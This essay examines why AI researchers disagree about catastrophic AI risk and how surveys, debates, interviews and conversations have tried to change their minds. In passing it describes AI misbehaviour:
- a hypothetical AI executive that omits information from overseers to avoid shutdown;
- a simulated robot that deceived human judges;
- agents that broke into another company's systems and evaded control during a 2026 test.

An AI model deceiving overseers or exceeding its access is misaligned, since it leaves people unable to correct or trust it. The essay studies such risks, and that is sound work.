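A lecture should help much less if researchers disagree because they picture AI differently. Suppose an engineer thinks of a language model as being like a spreadsheet, which has no aims and does nothing until somebody opens it. She can follow the argument that an agent with almost any goal will resist being switched off, but she thinks it applies to a machine that nobody is building. Watching an AI system do something a spreadsheet doesn't do, such as work around a restriction its operators had imposed, might change her mind.

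If researchers disagree about the risk because of their motives, the effect of a lecture depends on what listeners would lose by accepting its conclusion. A student who hasn't chosen a field loses little by deciding that AI is dangerous. A professor who has worked on AI for thirty years would have to accept that the work may have done harm. We would then expect the professor to resist the conclusion more than the student, even if both understand the lecture equally well, and to be easier to convince after retiring.

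All of these explanations can be true of the same person. They also apply to people who worry about AI. Those people may know little about machine learning, may be wrong to picture AI as a rival species, or may earn their living from that worry.

### The record of the knowledge-deficit model

Researchers have spent about forty years testing whether people who know more about science view it more positively. *Testing the cultural-invariance hypothesis* (Sturgis, Brunton-Smith and colleagues, 2024) used a survey of 149,014 people in 144 countries. People with more scientific knowledge had more positive attitudes to science in every country except Morocco, but the link was weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in knowledge was only about 0.16 standard deviations more positive. A 2008 analysis that pooled earlier surveys found 0.14. A better test of knowledge might reveal a stronger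 link, because one of the three questions in this crude test asked only whether people had ever heard of a vaccine.

The link also varies by topic and by group. Sturgis and colleagues cite a study in which people who knew more about the science of biofuels thought them riskier. *Scientists' Prioritization of Communication Objectives for Public Engagement* concludes that knowledge is rarely a dominant influence on attitudes to topics like climate change and vaccination. It matters more whether people think decision-makers are fair and share their values.

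People who know more about a subject can even disagree more about it. *The polarizing impact of numeracy, economic literacy, and science literacy* describes a large American survey by Dan Kahan and colleagues, in which people who knew more science were slightly less concerned about climate change than people who knew less, and more divided along cultural and political lines. A course on AI risk could also deepen disagreement if it gave both sides better arguments for what they already thought. But evidence seems to have this effect on few people. *Contested science* reports experiments in which only about 12% of people who read evidence on climate change, and 9% of those who read about nanotechnology, came away with a more extreme version of their earlier view.

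When teaching does seem to work, it can be hard to say why. *Both trust in, and polarization of trust in, relevant sciences have increased* cites a study of students who took lessons on genetics and evolution. The students whose understanding improved most also became more accepting of evolution, but those who accepted it could not give evidence for it when researchers asked. Perhaps the lessons persuaded them because they trusted their teacher rather than because they had learned the evidence.

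The best evidence that facts can change minds comes from research on conspiracy beliefs, which many psychologists had assumed were immune to evidence. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports that conversations with a chatbot that answered each person's own reasons with evidence substantially and lastingly reduced these beliefs. A lecturer can't tailor the facts to each of a hundred engineers, so a poor result from lectures doesn't prove that information is useless.

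These studies are about the general public, whose fear of a technology the original knowledge-deficit model blames on ignorance. Advocates of educating AI researchers instead blame ignorance for the researchers' lack of fear. A sceptic can argue that people fear AI because they don't understand machine learning, so the two sides disagree about which knowledge is missing. More than half of the researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey took roughly the sceptic's view.

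### Severin Field's survey of AI experts

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) tested the missing-knowledge explanation by surveying AI experts themselves. Field emailed 1,090 people, and 111 (about 10%) responded. Most of those invited had published at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. Field also invited about 100 doctoral students, about 20 LinkedIn contacts, and safety researchers from the Cambridge fellowship that funded the survey. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% worked on AI safety.

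Respondents rated how well they knew four ideas from AI safety and four from machine learning. They also said how much they agreed with nine statements, which Field based on objections AI researchers had raised in earlier interviews.

People who expected future AIs to be "tools without their own goals or drives" also tended to think that we can always turn off an AI that behaves badly, and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. They tended to want highly capable AI sooner and to know less about alignment research. Field calls this the "controllable tool" view. In the opposing view, which Field calls the "uncontrollable agent", advanced AI systems will spontaneously develop drives for self-preservation and control, and technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

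People split most clearly over whether we can always turn AIs off. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), those who wanted highly capable AI soon averaged 3.4, while those who never wanted it averaged 1.8. Academics averaged 2.9 and safety researchers 1.3. However, every average that Field reports for safety researchers is a multiple of one-seventh, so these figures probably come from only seven people.

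Field's clusters are groups of beliefs, so they don't show that experts belong to two camps. Many respondents held a mixture of the two views. Of those surveyed, 43% thought catastrophic risks were overstated and 77% thought technical researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth agreed with both statements. When Field asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one person named the belief that AIs "can be turned off if they behave badly", and another named the belief that AI would eventually destroy humans.

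Some of this disagreement is about facts, and some is about the meaning of words. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD on podcast debates about AI risk, separates definitional, factual, causal and moral premises. Experiments can help answer the factual question of whether operators can always turn an AI off. But two researchers could agree about everything an AI does when it books flights and corrects its own mistakes, and still disagree about whether it is a "tool", because the answer depends partly on what they mean by the word.

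### What the link between unfamiliarity and low concern shows

Many experts did not know the basic vocabulary of AI safety. Of all respondents, 33% had at most heard of the alignment problem. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means methods for supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors, and 63% for instrumental convergence.

Field mistakenly writes in the abstract that only 21% "had heard of" instrumental convergence. That figure is the share who knew it well or fairly well. Another 16% knew a little about it, so at least 37% had heard of it. The share is higher if any of the rest had come across the term without learning what it meant.

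Experts who knew the terms "scalable oversight" and "instrumental convergence" were more worried. Only 15% of those familiar with scalable oversight agreed that we can always turn AIs off, compared with 41% of everyone else. But only about 25 people were familiar with the term, so that 15% is about four people. Among those who knew instrumental convergence well, 29% thought future AIs would be tools without goals of their own, compared with 41% of the others. That gap would disappear if just two or three people had answered differently.

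The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that catastrophic risks are overstated was −0.23, so differences in familiarity account for roughly 5% of the variation in that belief (0.23 squared). With so few respondents, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.05 to −0.40. Field's conclusion that unfamiliarity "strongly correlated" with low concern is therefore too strong.

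The correlation also can't show that knowledge causes concern, since people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about AI safety. It covers all respondents, including the safety researchers, who knew the terms and were worried. A handful of them may account for much of the correlation. Experts interested in AI safety may also have been more willing to reply.

Experts can also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Of these experts, 43% had at most heard of empirical risk minimisation, a textbook name for choosing the model that makes the fewest errors on the training data, which most people in machine learning do all the time. Many probably also accepted something close to the conclusion of instrumental convergence without knowing its name, because 51% agreed that drives for self-preservation and control would emerge in sufficiently advanced AI. Sceptics can also point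 to Field's finding that the most worried respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the rest.

### What happened when people read or heard the arguments

Field's survey also included an experiment. Software randomly gave each respondent one of four short texts, which took less than five minutes to read:

- an excerpt from *Of Myths and Moonshine* by Stuart Russell on why alignment is difficult
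- an excerpt from *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a warning about several new technologies by the computer scientist Bill Joy
- an excerpt from *Situational Awareness* by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, which describes a dramatic near future
- a *WIRED* article on preventing the misuse of AI, which did not mention extinction and served as a comparison

When respondents rated the nine statements again afterwards, they were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. The texts had similar effects. Field takes this as a sign that experts hold stable worldviews that a short text can't shift.

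The experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each text. If individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of 0.8 points on the five-point scale, one text would have to move its readers about 0.7 points further than another for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Few people change their minds that much in five minutes. The result rules out a very large effect but is compatible with a modest one, and it is weak evidence about the effect of a term of seminars.

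In March 2026, Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, and the audience asked questions at the end. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. Their average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment, if AI companies carry on largely unimpeded, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the arguments before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

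Newcomers changed their estimates most, as the knowledge-deficit model predicts. But the model also predicts that people who had heard more about the arguments would arrive more worried, and they did not. The audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title, and few of them were likely to be AI researchers. There was no comparison group, and Soares helped assess his own talk. Some people may have raised their estimates because they felt it was expected, and nobody checked whether the change lasted.

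### The persuasion tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute gave people much longer to change one another's minds. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were experts on AI, nuclear war, disease or existential risk in general, and others were superforecasters. They first made forecasts alone. According to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), they then joined online groups of either experts or superforecasters and typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Experts and superforecasters later debated each other, and the Institute paid bonuses for persuasive arguments.

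In a 2022 exercise, AI experts thought extinction from AI by 2100 was about eight times as likely as superforecasters did. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

Some participants blamed the tournament's format. In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one said that feedback often took more than a week to arrive, and by then they had forgotten the question. They also never felt connected to their team, a dozen mostly anonymous usernames. Another commenter noted that 51% of the experts had dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Many people had hardly engaged with the other side, so the tournament didn't rule out that they disagreed because they didn't know each other's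 arguments.

### The adversarial collaboration on AI risk

The Institute tested this possibility with a smaller group in April and May 2023, using an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why and what evidence would change their minds. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, reports that 11 participants were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters and two experts from the tournament. Another 11 were concerned about AI and came mostly from AI safety or related research.

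For eight weeks the two groups debated on an online forum and held fortnightly video calls in pairs, with one person from each side. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31 hours. The sceptics read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, on why this century may be the most important in history. Most sceptics also attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk.

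| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of people within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
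| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The debate contributed little even to the small convergence. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them did so because politicians and the public had started to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Five sceptics raised their estimates and four lowered them.

A lack of knowledge doesn't explain this result well. At the end of the study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked everyone for the best arguments on both sides, and each group's summary of the other side's arguments closely matched what that side had written. The sceptics knew that alignment might be hard, that instrumental convergence was plausible and that competition could make companies careless. The concerned group knew that killing every human is difficult and that long chains of reasoning often fail.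 A few participants still complained that the other group misunderstood them, and some deeper understanding may take longer than eight weeks to acquire.

A difference in worldview fits the disagreement better. Both groups expected AI to surpass humans at most mental work this century, but they disagreed about what would follow. The concerned group reasoned that a species that meets a more intelligent one is in danger, because many large mammals died out when humans arrived on most continents. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly and that extinction would require many unlikely steps. They also distrusted theoretical arguments with several stages, whoever made them. A lecture that adds another stage to the argument is unlikely to persuade sceptics like these.

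The groups then looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether an independent evaluator would discover that AI systems could copy themselves, gain resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant by an expected 5% or so, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. This is an average over both possible answers, and a clear demonstration of these abilities could have a larger effect on the sceptics.

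The sceptics still cared about the danger. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk." Another thought policies should be the same whether the chance of 60% of humanity dying was 1% or 25%. Advocates may not need to raise such people's risk estimates to win their support for precautions.

The project included only 22 people, whom the Institute chose because they disagreed strongly. Most of the sceptics were forecasters rather than AI researchers, and sceptical engineers might have reacted differently. The project also doesn't show that people are unusually stubborn about AI. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that among scholars who had taken part in such projects, across a range of subjects, about 34% said that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

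### Yoshua Bengio's earlier resistance

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, is one of the best-known researchers to have changed their minds about catastrophic risk. He described why he took so long in a 2023 essay, *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. In 2019 he read a draft of Russell's book *Human Compatible* and understood its argument that humans might lose control of superhuman AI. But he still felt good about his research, and was "somehow looking the other way" on catastrophe.

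Bengio had built his career since 1986 around the idea that his research benefited humanity. He writes that it is painful to consider that one may have contributed to something very destructive, so people brush the thought aside or look for reassuring arguments. His case counts against the knowledge-deficit model, because he learned the argument four years before he acted on it.

Showing that motives caused the delay is harder. In 2019 Bengio also thought human-level AI was decades or centuries away, which was a reasonable basis for worrying about other things. ChatGPT impressed him within a month or two of its release in late 2022, and he became 90% confident that human-level AI would arrive in 5 to 20 years. New evidence about the pace of AI could explain his change of mind even if he had never felt discomfort.

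In a 2025 talk, *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, Bengio gave emotion a larger role. He said that he hadn't taken the arguments seriously until he thought about the future of his children and grandchild, and that love had made him change course. This is compatible with his earlier account, since a danger ten years away threatens a toddler more obviously than one a hundred years away. But people often misjudge why they changed their minds, and Bengio gave both accounts after he had changed his.

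*Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* mentions Bengio's many debates with his friend LeCun, whose views on some of these questions remain very different from his. Both men helped found the field, so pride in their life's work should affect them both. LeCun also spent years as a senior scientist at Meta, which sells AI, and this could have influenced his views. But Bengio, a professor in Montreal, held reassuring views for most of his career without a salary from Meta.

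The opinions of colleagues may matter as much as careers. In the adversarial collaboration, both groups thought that learning whether their peers had changed their minds by 2030 would tell them a lot about how worried to be. This could reflect a wish to fit in, but the Forecasting Research Institute thinks it more likely that people would take a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Either way, seeing someone like Bengio change his mind might persuade a researcher who wouldn't be persuaded by a lecture.

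### Advocates' motives

Bengio asks people on both sides, including himself, to look for the same biases in their own thinking. He now has a large stake in the danger being real, since he leads the International AI Safety Report and has said he will dedicate the rest of his life to reducing the risks. If he decided he had been wrong in 2023, he would have to admit it to an even larger audience than before.

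Other advocates also have something to lose. People who work at safety organisations depend on donors who take catastrophic risk seriously, and their friends often work in the same field. AI companies have mixed motives. *AI Risks*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, says that some people who warn about AI are motivated by potential revenue. A company that calls its product dangerously powerful is also advertising that power to customers, but it has reasons to play down the danger when a regulator asks.

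The persuasion tournament offers some evidence of bias among advocates. Karger and colleagues found that the people most worried about AI made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years, and that they overestimated how worried other participants were. We would expect this if people look for evidence that supports their beliefs, and do so more freely when nobody can soon prove them wrong. But the same pattern could appear if the danger is real and still some decades away, so the forecasts alone don't show which side is biased.

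The sceptics, meanwhile, underestimated short-term AI progress. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared the tournament's short-term predictions with what had happened by 2025. Superforecasters had given AI a 2.3% chance of gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by that summer, and experts 8.6%. The experts also underestimated AI progress, but by less. Across all 38 settled questions, however, more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about the risk by 2100, so neither side's record yet makes its long-term estimates more trustworthy.

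## One-to-one conversations with researchers

The persuasion tournament and the adversarial collaboration took months and changed few estimates. Advocates have also tried talking to one researcher at a time, for an hour or less. In a conversation, unlike a lecture, the advocate can find out what the researcher doubts and discuss only that. The best-documented attempts, none of which had a comparison group, are Vael Gates's interviews, Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with academics, and the calls that a non-profit called Arkose held until 2025.

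### Vael Gates's 97 interviews

In February and March 2022, Gates, then a postdoctoral fellow at Stanford, interviewed 97 AI researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each. According to the project's archive, *Interviews*, Gates chose 92 of them at random from people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading AI conferences. Gates chose the other five from outside recommendations.

Gates chose the people to email at random, but recalled that usually fewer than 5% of them replied. Gates thought that those who did were unusually sociable, had time to spare or wanted the payment. The email did not mention AI safety, so existing concern about the subject probably wasn't why they replied. Most interviewees were early in their careers. The median age was about 30, and 38 were doctoral students.

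Gates asked each person when, if ever, AI would be able to do every human job, and then used an imaginary AI chief executive to present two arguments. The alignment argument was that a highly intelligent system will fail to pursue exactly what its designers intended, and that this is dangerous. For example, the designers want the chief executive to maximise profit without exploiting people or running out of money, but they don't know how to turn all of that into something a machine can optimise. The instrumental convergence argument was that the AI would have a reason to avoid being shut down. If people want a one-page memo before they approve a plan, the AI can avoid shutdown by leaving out whatever would make them object.

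Of the 95 people who responded to the alignment argument, 55 called it valid at some point in the conversation and 58 called it invalid, so at least 18 did both within the hour. Many were probably working out their view as they talked, since only 41% of interviewees had heard of AI alignment. A similar share accepted the argument for instrumental convergence at some point (55 of 91).

People who rejected the alignment argument most often gave one of these reasons:

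- developers will solve alignment problems in the normal course of building AI
- humans have alignment problems too, and the world copes
- developers will test AI systems and fix the faults before release
- nobody will give an AI the kind of objective that causes the problem
- alignment doesn't need to be perfect

The most common objections to instrumental convergence were that designers would avoid objectives that create such incentives, and that humans and other AI systems would supervise the AI. Seventeen people thought misuse was a bigger problem than misalignment, and 11 thought humanity faced greater dangers than AI.

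Several of these objections concede part of the argument. A researcher who says that testing will catch the problem accepts that there will be one, so an advocate who responds by explaining misalignment again is arguing for something the researcher already believes.

### How much the follow-up shows

In late July 2022, Gates emailed 86 of the interviewees, and 82 replied. Of these, 42 (51%) said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 (15%) said it caused them to take new action at work. Even if the four people who didn't reply had all answered no, the shares would still be 49% and 14%.

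The meaning of the answers is less clear, because Gates didn't ask which beliefs had changed or in which direction. A researcher who became more certain that the worry was silly could truthfully have answered yes. People who never accepted the alignment argument were more likely to report a lasting effect than those who did (60% compared with 45%). "New action at work" could also mean anything from reading a paper to changing fields.

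There was also no control group, so nobody knows how many of the 82 would have changed their minds anyway. OpenAI announced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, between the interviews and the follow-up, and a researcher whose mind it changed might have credited the interview instead. Gates both held the interviews and sent the emails, and people like to be polite to somebody who spent an hour listening to them. A better study would have randomly assigned half the researchers to an equally long conversation about something else, and later asked everyone the same questions about AI.

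Gates tended not to ask sceptics whether they had changed their minds during the interview, especially if they seemed frustrated. Of the 58 people who answered, 24 (41%) said they had. If nobody else had, that would be 25% of all interviewees. The follow-up figures don't under-represent sceptics in this way, because the email went to them too.

None of the 12 people who took action had said during the interview that they were interested in alignment research (Gates, 2022, *Predicting researcher interest in AI alignment*). Eleven people who had expressed interest answered the follow-up, and none reported a new action. This could be chance, because if each had a 15% chance of acting, there would be a 17% chance that none did. Still, an advocate shouldn't judge a conversation by how enthusiastic the other person sounds.

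### Marius Hobbhahn's conversations with academics

In *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety*, Hobbhahn (2022) describes conversations he had with 100 to 200 people, mostly doctoral students, while studying in Tübingen, Germany. The total includes brief chats in front of a poster as well as long discussions. He reports impressions rather than measurements and warns that his pitch may simply have improved with practice.

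Hobbhahn had more success when he opened conversations with a technical problem rather than with extinction. For example, he might say that nobody can look inside a neural network and see why it gave an answer, and then ask what could go wrong if such a system became very powerful. When he began with extinction, people suspected him of wanting attention. He sympathises, because he is just as sceptical when someone says overusing fertiliser will end civilisation and he can't think how it would.

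Waiting to bring up extinction could leave people misinformed. A reader pointed out that misunderstandings will persist if advocates avoid mentioning it, and Hobbhahn replied that he only advises against starting with it. Many of his conversations reached the subject after half an hour, but a chat at a poster may last five minutes. Some academics he met thought AI safety meant fairness or self-driving cars, and they may go on thinking so if the conversation ends too early.

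Students were the most receptive, while postdoctoral researchers and professors were the quickest to dismiss the problem. Hobbhahn suggests this was because senior people's status depends on their existing research, they had little reason to defer to a student, and they had seen earlier waves of excitement about AI come to nothing. However, he had spoken to only a handful of professors. Gates found that age made no clear difference, and that researchers at higher-ranked universities were more sympathetic to the arguments. But *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that in AI Impacts' 2022 survey, researchers with at most five years' experience were more concerned than those with more. The evidence is too mixed to justify ignoring professors, who also decide what their students work on.

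Even people who agreed that the problem was serious rarely changed their work. Doctoral students need publications, and AI safety was then a risky subject for an academic career. Many preferred to describe their existing research as AI safety instead of changing it. Hobbhahn therefore stopped trying to convince people and began explaining why some researchers worry and what someone with the listener's skills could do about it. He still thinks talking to academics who won't change fields is useful, because they review papers and influence funding.

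In a later comment, Hobbhahn guessed that "probably still less than 1 in 10" people start spreading the message or meaningfully change their actions. By then he was mainly talking to lawmakers, journalists and members of civil society, so this isn't an estimate for AI researchers. It also isn't comparable with Gates's 15%, which includes any new action at work, however small.

### What became of Arkose

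Gates later founded Arkose, which offered similar conversations to professors, research engineers and other experienced people in machine learning. Between December 2023 and June 2025, Arkose held calls with 311 of them, and the calls lasted 37 minutes on average. Its staff explained catastrophic risks, discussed safety research related to the person's expertise, and suggested jobs, grants or training. Only 4% of people had more than one call.

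About half of the participants (52%) gave feedback straight after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is roughly 126 people, or 41% of everyone who had a call. Most expected only a small acceleration. Arkose's *Organizational Updates & Ways to Get Involved* gives details for 86 people from the first 161 calls. Of these, 62% thought the call had accelerated their involvement by up to three months, and 14% by three to twelve months. Three people (3.5%) reported a significant change of direction.

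In a 2025 funding appeal, Arkose reported that 62% of its calls came from emails to researchers with papers at leading conferences. In those calls, 46% of people knew nothing about AI safety beforehand. The other calls were with people generally more familiar with the field, some of whom came from safety training programmes. Someone already looking for a job in AI safety can easily say that a call sped things up, so the 78% figure doesn't show how often Arkose interested someone new to the field.

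Arkose wanted at least $200,000 to continue for another year, during which it expected to hold 300 to 800 calls. If 3 in every 161 calls led to a significant change of direction, as before, the money would have produced about 6 to 15 such changes, at $13,000 to $36,000 each. This estimate is crude because it leaves out Arkose's existing funds and any changes among people who gave no feedback, and it relies on what participants said minutes after a call. But if even half the changes were real and lasting, the calls would have been cheap compared with a researcher's salary.

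Arkose closed after no major funder agreed to support it. Its staff got little explanation, though several funders had said Arkose came close to meeting their standards. Arkose guessed that funders might fear that a bad call would put senior researchers off AI safety. The closure is therefore only weak evidence that the calls failed.

Arkose also surveyed people six months after their calls and reported that they had taken various concrete actions. When a reader asked about career changes and publications, Arkose declined to describe individual successes, citing privacy. No controlled trial of such conversations with AI researchers seems to have appeared since. The closest evidence from 2026 is Kestin and Soares's survey at Harvard, but it covered a public event, where nobody could address each person's doubts.

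### How to hold such a conversation

These accounts suggest a method, although nobody has tested it as a whole:

1. Ask what the person expects AI to be able to do, and by when.
2. Find the premise they reject.
3. Answer that one and leave the others alone.
4. Offer a paper about it.
5. Suggest a research problem close to their own work.

Gates found that people were rarely concerned about AI risk unless they expected AI to become capable of doing every job. Someone who thinks this will never happen has no reason to care whether such a system would resist being switched off. The advocate should therefore find out in the first five minutes whether the researcher expects it to happen.

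Asking researchers questions may not make them easier to persuade. In the field experiment *Listen for a change?* (2025), trained canvassers talked with 1,485 Americans for about ten minutes about illegal immigration. Some canvassers told a story about an undocumented immigrant, and some practised careful, non-judgmental listening. The story reduced prejudice for at least five weeks. The listening improved people's opinion of the canvasser but did not make the story more persuasive. So the reason to ask a researcher questions is to learn which concerns need an answer.

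Breaking the argument into parts helps identify the premise a researcher doubts. AI systems may become capable enough to run companies or do research. They may pursue something their designers didn't intend. People may fail to notice or correct this in time, and the result could be a catastrophe. A researcher who accepts all but one of these claims only needs to discuss that one.

Recent experiments on conspiracy beliefs support responding with facts. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) recruited 2,193 Americans, most of whom talked with an AI system that argued against a conspiracy theory they believed. The experiments varied one feature of the conversation at a time. The AI remained about as effective when participants knew it was meant to change their minds, when it was told to inform rather than persuade, and when it sent a single tailored message instead of holding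 a dialogue. It became much less effective only when it was told to persuade without facts or arguments.

These results fit Hobbhahn's advice to explain rather than convince. They fit less well with Gates's view, in *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, that the relationship between the two people matters a lot, as it does in therapy. Perhaps a good relationship matters mostly for getting a busy professor to talk at all. Gates also thinks that established researchers need a longer dialogue because their views are more settled. An advocate with equally relevant facts about AI risk should expect a smaller effect, because experts dispute the evidence, whereas many conspiracy theories are plainly false.

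Hobbhahn found that academics ignored blog posts but took papers seriously, even without peer review. In 2022 he offered them *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* and *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. Gates and Collin Burns ran a small test of readings and also found that material written for machine-learning researchers did better. An advocate today can offer newer work that demonstrates the disputed problem in a current system.

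The research problem matters because agreement alone rarely leads to action. Of the 55 interviewees whose interest Gates could classify, 13 were open to working on alignment, and nearly all of them wanted to learn more or to have a more specific question. Hobbhahn suggested that someone who trains systems by rewarding good behaviour could study how to design the rewards, and that someone who works on neural networks could study what happens inside them. To check that the researcher isn't just relabelling existing work, the advocate can ask what they would do differently.

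### An example about testing

Suppose Ruth, a safety researcher, is having coffee with Henrik, a professor who trains robots to pick things up. She asks what he expects AI to do in the next ten years. He expects it to do most office work and much of his own research, so they don't need to argue about progress. He also accepts that AI systems can learn the wrong goal, because his robots do it every week. But he isn't worried, because he expects companies to test their systems before release.

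Ruth asks Henrik how much he could conclude from a clean test result. If a system passes all of 10,000 independent tests, we can be 95% confident that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. If people use it a billion times a day, it could still fail about 300,000 times a day. The calculation also assumes that the system behaves the same way in tests as in use. Ruth reminds Henrik of a simulated robot that OpenAI researchers described in 2017. They trained it on people's judgments of whether it had grasped an object, and the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be holding the object. A more capable system might also learn to satisfy its testers without doing what they want.

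She adds that a company may use a dangerous system long before releasing it. Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear answer, half expected that a company with a model that could do AI research would keep it for internal use, and only a fifth expected public release. Some thought companies would not want to help competitors, and others thought the computing power would be worth more inside the company. A test just before release would then come after months of internal use. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems in 2026 did so during a test.

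Henrik's best reply is that no sensible engineer relies on a single test before release. Microsoft's *AI Testing and Evaluation* discusses how people test other general-purpose technologies, such as genome editing and nanotechnology, both on their own and in the settings where they will be used. An AI company can likewise test a model before its own staff use it, release it to a few customers, watch what happens and withdraw it if necessary. Most of the 300,000 failures would be things like a wrong date in a letter, and the company would learn from them how the model fails. Henrik also points out that people caught every problem Ruth has mentioned. Testing only has to find the dangerous faults while people can still undo the damage.

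This is a good reply, and Ruth should say so. She now has to argue that the first serious failure might be irreversible, because showing that tests are imperfect is no longer enough. A company can withdraw a model that gives bad tax advice, but it can't take back instructions for a pathogen once somebody has followed them. She can also say that we can't infer from the problems people caught how many they missed. Henrik may answer that this gives him no reason to think they missed any.

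The question is now how often testers miss a serious flaw that someone has hidden on purpose, and an experiment could help answer it. Ruth can send Henrik a paper on the subject and suggest that he train one of his robots with a hidden fault, then ask a colleague to find it. Henrik may go home no more worried than before, but he can state the strongest objection to his view and has an experiment he might run.

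### Objections that progress has overtaken

When Gates held the interviews, GPT-3 was the example of an impressive language model. Of the interviewees, 22% thought that AI would never be able to do every human job, most commonly because they couldn't see it happening given the progress at the time. Kestin and Soares note that AI systems have since performed well enough to win the International Mathematical Olympiad, more than a decade earlier than forecasters in 2021 expected, so sceptics now need a different reason to doubt that AI will do every job.

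Some interviewees said they would need to see alignment problems in existing systems before working on them. They can now study incidents such as the break-in at Hugging Face. There is also less reason to fear that nobody would publish such work, since Field and colleagues report that ICML, one of the conferences from which Gates recruited, scheduled a workshop on self-improving AI for 2026.

AI progress has weakened other objections without refuting them. Interviewees thought designers would avoid objectives that make an AI evade control. OpenAI's agents evaded control although nobody had intended them to, even if poor cybersecurity explains much of the incident. Another objection is that humans will supervise AI. People did stop those agents, which supports this objection, but automated research makes supervision harder.

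The remaining objections are about as strong as they were in 2022. AI assistants follow instructions far better than GPT-3 did, so a sceptic can fairly say ordinary development has solved part of the alignment problem. No one knows yet whether it will solve the rest in time. Improving the models also can't settle whether imperfect alignment is good enough, because that depends on how much power people give AI systems and whether they can take it back.

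## Papers, talks, experiments and incidents as means of persuasion

A conversation reaches one researcher at a time, whereas an essay or a recorded talk can reach thousands. But a writer has to guess which premise readers doubt. Several groups have tested which messages work best, though mostly on the public rather than on researchers. The two most famous researchers to change their minds, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, did so as they watched AI systems become more capable.

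### Which texts machine-learning researchers preferred

In 2022 Vael Gates and Collin Burns showed eight introductions to AI safety to about 28 people who had published at leading machine-learning conferences. Participants all received the same texts and talks in the same order, and rated each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was.

The favourite was the opening of *More Is Different for AI*, a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley. He argues that AI systems often behave in new ways as they grow, so current systems are an imperfect guide to future ones. Gates's talk about the 97 interviews and an essay by Sam Bowman, who studies language models, came next. Pieces by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Stuart Russell ranked in the middle. An essay by the analyst Ajeya Cotra on why alignment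 could be hard came second to last, and a talk by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith on AI systems that seek power came last.

In their comments, participants asked for experimental evidence and for authors who do AI research. They disliked philosophical reasoning and an emphasis on fear. Hobbhahn found the same in his conversations with academics.

Gates and Burns didn't ask whether any text had changed the reader's mind, so an excellent essay on an unrelated subject might have scored highest on their measures. Steinhardt's posts hardly mention alignment and make no explicit claim about extinction, so a researcher could agree with every word and carry on as before. Nobody has the data to settle whether his posts or Gates's talk would have more effect. One critic guessed the talk would, because viewers would at least learn that alignment is a field of research and why some people fear a catastrophe.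 Another thought Steinhardt's readers might work out the worrying implications for themselves a few months later.

The pilot also can't separate the effect of a text from the effect of its author's reputation. Researchers may find a claim insightful from a Berkeley professor but speculative from a stranger. Swapping the authors' names would test this, but Gates lacked the money and the access to researchers. Reputation can't explain the whole ranking, because Gates, who isn't an AI researcher, came near the top, while Russell, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI, came in the middle. Gates's talk may also have benefited from reporting what AI researchers themselves think, and from the participants knowing that Gates was running the survey.

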